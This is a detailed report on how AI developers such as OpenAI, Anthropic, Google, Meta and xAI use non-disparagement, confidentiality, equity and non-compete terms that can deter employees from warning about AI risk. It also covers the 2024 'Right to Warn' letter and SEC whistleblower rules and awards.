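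Anthropic has added a less common restriction. After those two opportunities, most employees must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many must then wait 60 days before a sale, which is twice the regulatory minimum Mint reports. The policy is meant to prevent insider trading and to let executives discuss sensitive information more openly with staff, which could even help employees notice problems.

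These limits are poorly suited to punishing one critic because they apply to whole groups of shareholders, but they can still discourage her from speaking. If the employee in the example published a warning that cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $500,000 on paper across her vested and unvested equity. That is more than her combined expected loss from cancellation and exclusion, and she would lose it even if nobody at the company retaliated. During a lock-up, she could not sell most of her shares before the price fell further.

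### Ordinary pay, and the freedom that money buys

Companies have good reasons to pay in equity that are unrelated to silencing employees. Equity lets a young company hire people it could not afford to pay in cash, and vesting encourages them to stay. Limiting how much each employee can sell can spread a buyer's money among more of them.

Taking equity back after misconduct is also common, and a company has an obvious case for doing so if someone sells its secrets to a competitor. Mary Russell, a stock-options lawyer, told TechCrunch that it was unusual for a traditional start-up to be able to buy back vested shares without a "bad-actor" dismissal, and that excluding people from tender offers for cause also sounded unusual. Her comments suggest that SpaceX's terms went further than most. A narrow forfeiture clause is easier to defend if someone independent decides whether misconduct occurred,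 because a company that decides alone can treat an unwelcome disclosure as misconduct.

Money from earlier share sales can make employees more willing to speak out. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Sellers in OpenAI's October 2025 tender received an average of up to about $11 million each. Someone with that much money can afford to lose her remaining equity, even if she would much rather keep it.

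Employees who are rich enough not to care about dismissal mostly joined early. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff had joined within the previous 21 months. If their first grants vested evenly over four years, more than half of each would still be unvested. These newer employees can see dangers too, but they have had the least time to become that rich.

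Large equity stakes don't silence every employee, even while a company prepares to list. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. The Irish Times reported that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down". But both were giving general views about AI risk in a week when their chief executives also supported slowing down. An employee with evidence that her company had skipped a promised test would have more reason to worry about her shares.

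## Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms at other AI developers

AI developers besides OpenAI have restricted what their people could say. Anthropic paid some departing staff to stay silent, while Google and xAI put restrictions in the contracts of current workers. Developers rarely publish these contracts, so most of what outsiders know comes from former employees, lawsuits and statements companies made under pressure.

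### Anthropic's severance agreements

A few weeks after OpenAI's reversal in May 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar accusation against Anthropic, writing that it had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. He based this on private information he could not share. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022, soon confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed such an agreement after six months at the company. He received a cash payment and had no equity for Anthropic to threaten.

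Nanda also published the wording. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, which ruled out true criticism as well as lies, and he had to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. He could still make protected disclosures under British employment law, report crimes to the police and report regulatory breaches to a regulator. But he could not have told a conference audience that Anthropic was reckless, or explained why he was declining to comment.

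Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer to advise Nanda, which he thought was unusual and to the company's credit. He negotiated changes to other terms but did not object to the hidden non-disparagement clause. He wrote that, in hindsight, he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing to sign. The lawyer's job was to protect Nanda's interests, and nobody in the negotiation represented the public.

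Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. Anthropic thus began changing its agreements soon after the OpenAI story broke but explained this publicly only after Habryka's accusation.

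McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, though Nanda's clearly prohibited him from doing so. When Habryka pressed the point, McCandlish answered, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He said that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

He first offered a limited release. Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and anyone with other worries could email human resources. Nanda asked for and received a release from both the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses, though he could not promise that others would get one. He then wrote that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic but worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward. His criticism was mild, but while he was bound, readers could not have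 known that and would have had reason to discount his praise too.

Nanda's case also undercuts OpenAI's decision to leave mutual agreements out of its general release. His provision was mutual, and Anthropic released him from it while saying that it would continue to honour its own obligations. A company can therefore free an employee to speak and still be bound to silence itself.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, treats the episode as a change of policy. According to its *Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. The company's written commitment is narrower. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows non-disparagement clauses as long as they do not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist. A researcher could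 still sign away her right to criticise Anthropic's treatment of its staff. She might also have to argue about whether a complaint over military work counts as a safety concern.

### What the company gives in return for silence

American companies often ask for a non-disparagement promise in return for severance pay, which the law does not always require them to offer (Fortune, 2023). During the layoffs of early 2023, Twitter offered up to three months of pay and benefits, and Salesforce offered up to five.

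An employee who turns down severance gives up only money she did not already have. On a hypothetical salary of $300,000, five months' pay is $125,000, less than a tenth of the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. If she has savings and time to think, the deal can be fair to her. It may still be bad for the public, which has no say in the agreement and may need her warning.

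Requiring silence in return for vested equity is much harder to defend, because an employee who refuses ends up worse off than if the company had made no offer. That is why OpenAI's exit agreements caused more anger than Anthropic's, even though the promise of silence was secret in both.

An employee who must agree to silence as a condition of being hired gets something new in return, the job. She can also compare the offer with others before she has turned them down or moved house. But she has to sign before she knows what she will see, so her promise covers dangers that nobody has discovered yet, while a departing employee can weigh her severance pay against the dangers she knows about. A hiring condition can also cover the whole workforce, including people who never receive severance.

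Such breadth is reasonable for confidentiality, because a company has to trust its staff with secrets from their first day. A lifelong non-disparagement clause is much harder to justify at that stage, because it protects the company's reputation even when the employee has no secret to reveal.

### Contracts at xAI, Google and Meta

xAI described its standard confidentiality agreement when it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) says that every employee must sign the agreement as a condition of employment. It covers trade secrets, but also "any other non-public information that a competitor of Company could use" to xAI's disadvantage. The duty continues after the employee leaves. She may disclose such information only if her work requires it or an officer of the company expressly authorises it.

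Suppose the safety tester who discovered a skipped test worked at xAI. A competitor could use the news to win xAI's customers, so the company could call it confidential, even though it would not help anyone build a better model. The tester would also have agreed that even a threatened breach causes "immediate and irreparable injury", which would help xAI ask a court to stop her before she spoke. The complaint quotes only the terms that xAI wanted to enforce, so the full contract may contain exceptions for whistleblowers.

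xAI can also require departing employees to certify that they have returned every company document, and to let it check personal computers on which they kept confidential information. A tester who had saved the test records as evidence would have to hand them over, refuse to sign or sign a false statement. xAI accused Li of fraud over his certificate as well as breach of contract.

Google's restriction covers opinions too. Andreas Kirsch challenged the ban on criticism, but it stayed in existing contracts. An executive has said that Google will not enforce the ban after employees leave. Employees who rely on this assurance also have to trust future executives to honor it.

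Google DeepMind uses non-compete clauses and long notice periods to limit where some employees can work next. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set period after she leaves. During a long notice period, she is still employed and paid, but the company may give her no work, which is known in Britain as garden leave. These terms matter most in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, because California does not enforce most non-compete clauses.

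TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that DeepMind barred some staff for months from joining competitors such as OpenAI or Microsoft. The restrictions particularly affected people working on its Gemini models, and some senior researchers faced a full year of paid garden leave. Google defended its terms as standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*, former DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas advised people not to sign such contracts. Refusing is easier for a researcher with several offers than for someone who needs a steady income.

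Neither garden leave nor a non-compete clause forbids criticism, and an employee on garden leave still receives her salary. But she could lose that salary if she speaks out, and her knowledge of an unreleased model may be a year old by the time her leave ends. A non-compete clause can also delay or prevent her from taking a job at a competitor, which would otherwise make dismissal less harmful.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy a reasonable score, but finds the policy undermined by "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent. That description fits the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Meta barred from promoting her book about Facebook. Transformer reports that at a public event in London in late 2025, she theatrically sealed her lips whenever the conversation turned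 to Facebook and gestured to the writer Cory Doctorow to answer instead. She was a policy director, not an AI researcher, but Meta's AI staff can see how the company treated her.

| Company | Known term | Whom it binds | Revision or latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-disparagement, in some cases with a duty to keep the agreement secret | People who accepted severance agreements, and some employees outside the US | Began removing the terms in June 2024 and offered releases that July; the July 2026 policy exempts safety concerns |
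| Google | Lifelong ban on criticising the company | Staff whose contracts contain the clause | By October 2026, an executive had said Google would not enforce it against people who left; existing contracts did not change |
| Google DeepMind | Non-compete clauses and up to a year of paid leave | Some staff, especially on Gemini, with the longest leave for some senior researchers | Google defended the terms as standard in April 2025 |
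| Meta | Non-disparagement agreement | At least one former employee | Meta was still enforcing it according to the July 2026 index |
| xAI | Broad duty of confidentiality during and after employment | Every employee | xAI sued a former engineer under the agreement in August 2025 |

### Contractors and data workers

Promises to employees may not protect everyone who works on a model. Anthropic's July 2026 commitment on non-disparagement names employees, candidates and former employees, but not contractors, although Nanda's agreement called him "the Consultant". A contractor would have to rely on the policy's next sentence, which doesn't specify who signs but states that any non-disparagement clause Anthropic offers will allow the signer to raise safety concerns.

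Data workers, who label training examples and rate models' answers, are in an even weaker position. They may see a model's harmful answers before the public does, but many work for an outside supplier, so a developer's promise to its own employees may not cover them. A data worker who has to sign an NDA to get work is easier to replace than a senior researcher and is unlikely to have equity or a lawyer. Nanda had a lawyer, paid for by Anthropic, and still accepted the hidden clause. Someone without a lawyer is less likely to notice such a clause and has more to fear from objecting to it.

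### Why companies want confidentiality

The Li case shows why developers want strong contracts. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted in a handwritten statement that he took the files, and that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars in research. These are one side's allegations, and they concern trade secrets rather than whistleblowing. But a developer would have little reason to fund research if it could not stop employees from taking it to a competitor.

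Secrecy also protects the public. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them may be able to run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists the security controls it planned in October 2024, including several levels of staff clearance, approval by more than one person for access to weights, and fake weights to expose intruders. Some technical details are dangerous even without the weights. A tester who publishes the exact instructions that made a model produce a cyberattack warns the public but also helps attackers.

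Evidence of danger can itself be sensitive. Anthropic's policy used to require the company to share its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has required sharing them with at least 200 employees. That minimum is less than 4% of the 5,300 people who worked there in September 2026. Anthropic explained that some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely. Other staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions, but the policy now guarantees fewer people access to the details that might worry them most.

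### What a narrower clause would look like

These arguments support confidentiality, but not a ban on criticism. If a former employee invents a story about the company, the company may be able to sue her for defamation (Fortune, 2024). Employers can fairly complain that they often cannot answer a former employee's account without revealing private details about her or her colleagues. That might justify limiting personal attacks, but it does not justify stopping her from saying that a model is unsafe.

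Anthropic already uses a narrower confidentiality rule for the outside experts who review its Risk Reports. The reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as intellectual property, national-security matters or a model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Developers could offer employees similar terms.

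A confidentiality clause could list what employees must keep secret, including model weights, source code, training methods, customers' data and instructions that would help someone cause harm. It could expressly allow them to disclose the agreement itself and whether the company had run the safety tests it promised. If employees could not explain a warning without secret material, the clause could let them take that material to a regulator or an independent expert named in the contract.

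Under this clause, the safety tester could say publicly that her company had skipped a promised test for cyberattack risk, but she could not publish attack code the model had written. Under xAI's definition of confidential information, she could be sued for either.

A company might object that even a general description of test results can help competitors by showing that a new ability is achievable. The clause could therefore keep such results confidential until the model's release, except in reports to a regulator. The company would have a much weaker case for delaying news of a skipped test, because that news would not show competitors how to build the model.

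## The 2024 open letter on a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel equity, thirteen insiders published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted every frontier developer to promise to let its people speak about risk, whatever their contracts said. Daniel Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free.

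### Who signed

| Employer | Current employees | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 anonymous | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler and 2 anonymous |
| Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda (formerly of Anthropic) | Ramana Kumar |

The four signatories still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Nanda, who had not yet revealed his secret agreement with Anthropic, was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. He said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. He was still at Google DeepMind when AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wrote about the case. His continued employment is weak evidence that signing was safe, because he had not accused anyone of anything.

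The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, and Hinton had left Google to talk more freely about the dangers of AI.

The thirteen signatories were a tiny share of OpenAI's present and past staff. Most employees had threatened to quit in late 2023 unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive, so the signatories are unlikely to have spoken for the whole company. But their argument does not depend on how many people signed, because only a few people may be able to see a danger.

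### The argument

The signatories reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to humans losing control of AI systems and possibly dying out.
2. AI companies know things the public does not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how great the different risks are.
3. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They have only weak duties to share what they know with governments, none to share it with civil society, and not all of them will volunteer it.
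4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable.
5. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal acts, and some employees reasonably fear retaliation.

Companies should therefore promise to let insiders raise concerns about risk and not to punish them for it.

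The third premise was sound in 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety-testing plans, but TIME noted that they did not have to make this information public. The fourth premise would be weaker if a capable regulator existed, but it would probably still hold, since even the Securities and Exchange Commission, with all its powers, pays for tips.

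The signatories asked the companies for a voluntary promise, even though they did not trust those companies to volunteer information. Hilton said this promise would help the public check whether the companies kept their other promises. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for assessing dangerous abilities in its models. He thought the plan was well drafted, but a team without enough time to carry it out had nobody to tell except the company. A broken promise not to retaliate is also easier to notice than a skipped test, because the employee who is punished will know it happened, even if she cannot prove why.

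### What the four commitments would change

Under the letter's principle on disparagement, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering" a vested economic benefit. With that promise in place, Kokotajlo could have left OpenAI with both his equity and his freedom to criticise it. "Hindering" is broader than cancelling, so the promise would probably also stop a company from excluding a critic from a tender offer. It would not protect unvested equity, which is often the larger sum, and a company could still forbid criticism unrelated to risk.

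**An anonymous process.** Current and former employees would have a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An employee could check for herself that the company would not trace her, instead of having to trust it as she would with an ordinary hotline. An outside body might, for example, run the system and never pass on names.

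The board needed to be on the list as much as the outsiders did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the company had given him an official warning for sending its board a memo about poor security. But no system can always hide who made a report. If only three people knew that the company had skipped a test, the safety tester's manager could guess who had reported it without seeing her name.

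**Open criticism.** The company would support a culture of open criticism and let insiders raise concerns about risk with the public, the board, regulators and independent experts, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. The tester could write under her own name that her employer's safety plan was too weak. She could probably mention the skipped test too, since it is hardly intellectual property. But the company might still call the skipped test confidential, and the signatories proposed a stricter rule for confidential information.

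**Public disclosure as a last resort.** Under that rule, a company would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risk after other processes had failed. If the tester reported the skipped test and nobody answered, the company would not dismiss or sue her for going to a newspaper. The signatories did not define failure, however. If the board investigated and decided that the test had been unnecessary, the tester and the board might disagree about whether the process had failed.

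### How the companies replied

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Employees could take concerns to either, but neither was the independent organisation the signatories had in mind.

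OpenAI also told Android Authority that it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements, though Piper knew that mutual agreements such as Ilya Sutskever's were an exception. The company also warned that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and damage America's lead in AI. Google declined to comment to the New York Times.

### Secrets, trust and hazardous detail

The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Thezvi quotes his reply to the signatories at length in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam supported whistleblower protection in principle, but he thought that confidential information from a frontier developer could be outright dangerous and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to release it on their own judgment. He would have preferred a narrow right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

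Achiam overstated what the signatories had asked for. They excluded trade secrets from open criticism, limited the last resort to information related to risk, and said that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that insiders should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. His narrower right would not help the safety tester, because the skipped test is confidential. But he was right about one gap, since the signatories protected intellectual property explicitly and dangerous information only by implication, through the word "unnecessarily". They could have added a flat ban on publishing instructions that would help an attacker while giving up little.

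Saunders later showed that a serious warning does not need such instructions. In September 2024 he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had long periods when security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) described the danger clearly enough for a senator to ask about it, but did not explain how to carry out the theft.

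Achiam also worried about trust inside the company. He argued that developers had long let employees talk openly about AI catastrophe on the understanding that employees would not share confidential information. If safety researchers announced that they might break this rule, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would see fewer of the dangers they were supposed to catch.

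Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, based on her own experience. Colleagues there had included her in launch discussions, knowing that her ethical concerns could delay or stop a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example answers only part of the objection, since a colleague who argues against a launch in a meeting is much less threatening than one who might later call a reporter. How much the fourth commitment would reduce trust probably depends on how often people used it. If they went public only after a board had ignored them, product teams would have little to fear.

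thezvi accepted the first three commitments but thought the fourth would do more harm than good. In his view, an employee who sees an extreme danger should break the rules and take the consequences, though companies should at least not sue or blacklist her. This would deter frivolous leaks. It would also deter anyone who is fairly sure of a danger but cannot afford to be wrong, and uncertainty of that kind is normal in AI.

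Saunders and Ziegler defended the fourth commitment as a way to get the second. A company has little reason to build a working reporting process if it faces no consequences for lacking one. If employees may go public until a good process exists, the company can end that freedom by creating one. This seems the best argument for the commitment, although someone other than the company would have to judge whether the process is good.

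### A letter with few allegations

Some readers wanted to know what the signatories had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the New York Times story that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer expected people's reactions to the letter to depend on their existing views of the AI safety movement. Newsday reported that several signatories had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Ziegler answered that the group also cared about fairness, misuse and lost jobs.

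The confidentiality agreements could plausibly explain the lack of detail, as Platformer acknowledged, but outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were barred from saying more or had little more to say. Journalists called them whistleblowers, though their letter was mostly a demand for the right to blow the whistle. Readers can judge that demand without knowing whether OpenAI was behaving recklessly.

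### How far companies had moved by late 2026

- **Disparagement: partly met.** OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped or narrowed their clauses, but Google and Meta had kept theirs at last report.
- **An anonymous process: partly met.** California has required certain AI companies to set up anonymous channels since the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, but a company channel falls short of a verifiably anonymous line to regulators and independent experts.
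- **Open criticism: partly met, and less secure than it was in the summer.** Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have criticised the pace of AI development in public, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 made the limits harder to see.
- **Public disclosure as a last resort: unmet.** No frontier developer appears to have promised not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information after other routes have failed.

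The third verdict is the most debatable. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) commits the company to protecting "robust and good faith internal discussion", a narrower commitment than protecting public criticism. In practice its staff went further, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* by October 2026, whereas only four had signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024, all anonymously. But Altman had agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, so the petition is weak evidence of how the company treats criticism its leaders dislike.

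In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that until their dismissal employees could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They said former colleagues had since become afraid to do so. They have an interest in criticising the decision, which makes their praise for the years before it more believable. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the company's explanation that the researchers had broken "the trust essential to our work". Achiam had made trust the limit of open debate in 2024, and two years later OpenAI's staff still could not be sure where that limit was.

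### From company promises to campaigns for law

The signatories addressed companies, but lawmakers and campaigners soon took up their case. Saunders attached the full text to his Senate testimony and asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had been interested in gag clauses for at least ten years, cited the letter in a footnote when he wrote to OpenAI about its NDAs. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, also wrote to Altman, citing the New York Times story about the signatories.

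When Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, supported it by praising the people behind the letter. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* quotes him calling such insiders "the heart and soul of accountability". Sayidali and colleagues cited the letter again in August 2026 to argue for strengthening the proposals before Congress.

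The bill would cover serious dangers as well as illegal acts, but it would not cover disclosures to the press, so the signatories would not get their fourth commitment. Bullock and Arnold explain that campaigners wanted a statute because OpenAI's retreat in 2024 left the law unchanged, and another developer could still offer its staff equally broad contracts.

Lawmakers have also continued to press the companies directly. At the end of October 2026, after the three dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also wanted the company to keep its pause on models until independent oversight existed.

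## Complaints to regulators about AI developers

In a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that became public in July 2024, OpenAI insiders accused the company of using contracts that unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to the agency. Unlike the right-to-warn signatories, who were asking companies for permission to talk to regulators, these insiders argued that federal law already allowed them to talk to the SEC.

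### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

The complaint relied on a rule that the SEC adopted after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Under Rule 21F-17(a), which National Law Review prints in full, nobody may do anything to impede a person from contacting SEC staff directly to report a suspected breach of securities law. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against someone who makes such a report. The rule exempts some information about a lawyer's work for a client.

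A contract can violate SEC Rule 21F-17(a) even if the company never enforces it. National Law Review explains that several companies that settled with the SEC in September 2024 had to pay because of the wording of their agreements, without evidence that it had silenced anyone. OpenAI defended its equity terms by saying it had never cancelled anyone's units, but that sort of defence would not help a company accused under the rule.

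The rule also applies outside employment, so a company may not use a contract to stop a client or an investor from contacting the SEC. An employee who contacts the agency can deal with its staff without the consent of her company's lawyers. But the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* page states that only the agency can bring a case under the rule, so an engineer who finds an unlawful clause in her contract can send the SEC a tip but can't use the rule to sue her employer.

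### The complaint against OpenAI

The complaint came from "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, then wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July 2024. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the letter public on 13 July. The letter alleged four defects in OpenAI's agreements and cited earlier SEC cases for each.

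| Alleged defect | How it could discourage a report | Earlier cases cited |
|---|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clause made no exemption for reports to the SEC | Accusing the company of fraud would breach the contract | Brink's (2022) |
| Staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | An employee would have to tell the company she was about to report it | KBR (2015), Guggenheim Securities (2021) |
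| Staff had to keep the agreement itself secret | She could not safely show the SEC the unlawful clauses | J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) |
| Staff had to give up whistleblower awards | She would take the same risks with no prospect of payment | BlueLinx (2016), BlackRock (2017) |

If the lawyers described it correctly, the consent requirement was the most damaging of the four because it made a confidential report impossible. The missing exemption would have been the easiest to avoid. Anthropic's secret agreement with Neel Nanda was restrictive, but it expressly let him report regulatory breaches to a regulator.

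OpenAI replied that it wanted to protect its employees' rights and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, as heise's *OpenAI* reports. This change fixed the first defect for future leavers, but not the consent requirement or the waiver of awards. OpenAI also said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The complainants' lawyers argued that such reforms should not end the matter, because the SEC had penalised KBR, an engineering company, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording.

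Within weeks, U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI asking it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees. On 1 August, Grassley asked Altman for the revised contracts and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. An answer of zero requests would have been ambiguous, since employees who feared the company's reaction would not have asked.

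No SEC charge or penalty against OpenAI over these agreements had become public by December 2026. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the complaint and closed the case, or never opened one.

### What a penalty would look like

Regulatory & Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023) counted nearly two dozen enforcement actions under the rule between 2015 and October 2023, most of them about the wording of agreements with employees. The SEC settled seven more in September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Continues Scrutiny of Provisions That Might Impede Whistleblowers* (2024).

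KBR was the first, in April 2015. Its confidentiality statement dated from before Dodd-Frank, but the SEC still held the company responsible for it. KBR agreed to try to contact US employees who had signed the statement since August 2011 and tell them they did not need its general counsel's permission to approach the government.

Guggenheim Securities paid $208,912 over a similar consent requirement. From 2016 to 2020, its compliance manual barred staff, under threat of discipline, from contacting any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department (National Law Review's *SEC Alleges Employer's Compliance Manual Violates Rule 21F-17* quotes the passage).

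Monolith Resources is the closest precedent for OpenAI because it was a privately held technology company that used its separation agreements to make departing employees waive whistleblower awards. The agreements still allowed them to file a claim with any government agency. SEC (2023) announced a penalty of $225,000, which took into account that Monolith had since told former employees they could collect awards. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* called the case the first of its kind against a private company and reported that 22 people had signed the agreements.

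J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that required clients to keep secret the facts of their disputes with the firm and the existence of the agreements.

Monolith's penalty was about $10,000 per signature. At that rate, OpenAI would have owed about $5 million for the roughly 500 people who may have signed its exit agreements. The SEC does not set penalties per signature, so this is only a rough guide. Even a penalty as large as J.P. Morgan's would have been about 0.02% of OpenAI's $80 billion valuation at the time.

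A formal notice to everyone who had signed the agreements would probably have mattered more than a fine. OpenAI's emails in 2024 left some former employees unsure which terms still bound them. An SEC order could have made clear that they were free to report to the agency, though it would not have freed them to talk to a newspaper.

Only the SEC can enforce its whistleblower rule, and it became less likely to penalize a developer for an unlawful contract clause after Gensler left in January 2025. Cooley's *SEC Public Companies Enforcement* (2025) explains that his successor, Paul Atkins, has concentrated on traditional fraud rather than technical violations. The agency could easily see a contract that may have silenced nobody as a technical violation. By the autumn of 2025, it had gone several months without filing a new case under the rule. Its enforcement actions of all kinds fell from 201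 in the first half of fiscal year 2025 to 67 in the first half of fiscal year 2026, according to *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026).

### What the SEC pays whistleblowers

The SEC must pay an award to someone who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects, and if a case has several whistleblowers, they share it. Reporting the problem inside the company first can raise the percentage, while unreasonable delay in reporting can lower it.

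The threshold makes a complaint about contract wording unlikely to earn the whistleblower money. A penalty of $225,000, like Monolith's, would earn them nothing, while one of $18 million would earn them between $1.8 million and $5.4 million.

Most people who apply for an SEC whistleblower award get nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards totaling more than $60 million to 48 people and denials to 275, a success rate of about one in seven. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people.

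The SEC's total whistleblower awards have fallen since fiscal year 2023, when it granted $600 million to 68 people. In *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, Wang (2026) counted just over $88 million in fiscal year 2026 up to 10 August, nearly 90% of it for three people. Wang's figures give an average award of about $3.3 million, up from $1.25 million the year before, which contradicts the article's title. However, more than half of the recipients got less than $500,000.

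The employee in the earlier example expected to lose $1.94 million by speaking out. Even the maximum award of 30% would cover that loss only if the SEC collected about $6.5 million, and the SEC would first have to bring a case and win it, which can take years. The prospect of an award may persuade someone who is already close to reporting, but it gives an AI researcher with a large equity grant little protection against financial loss.

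### Turning a safety concern into a securities complaint

The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) said that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from raising legitimate concerns about AI safety with federal regulators. Rule 21F-17(a) protects only reports of possible securities violations, and releasing a dangerous model is not one. To use the rule, an insider has to show how the danger may have made something the company told investors false or misleading.

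Suppose the safety tester who discovered the skipped test writes this to the SEC:

> The company released a new model without testing whether it could enable a severe cyberattack. I believe people could be hurt.

This report fails as a securities complaint, even if every word is true. It mentions no investor and no false statement, so the company could hold her to her NDA without breaking Rule 21F-17(a). A better version would be:

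> In March the company told investors that it tests every model for cyberattack risk before release. In June it released a model without that test. I attach the investor presentation and the test log.

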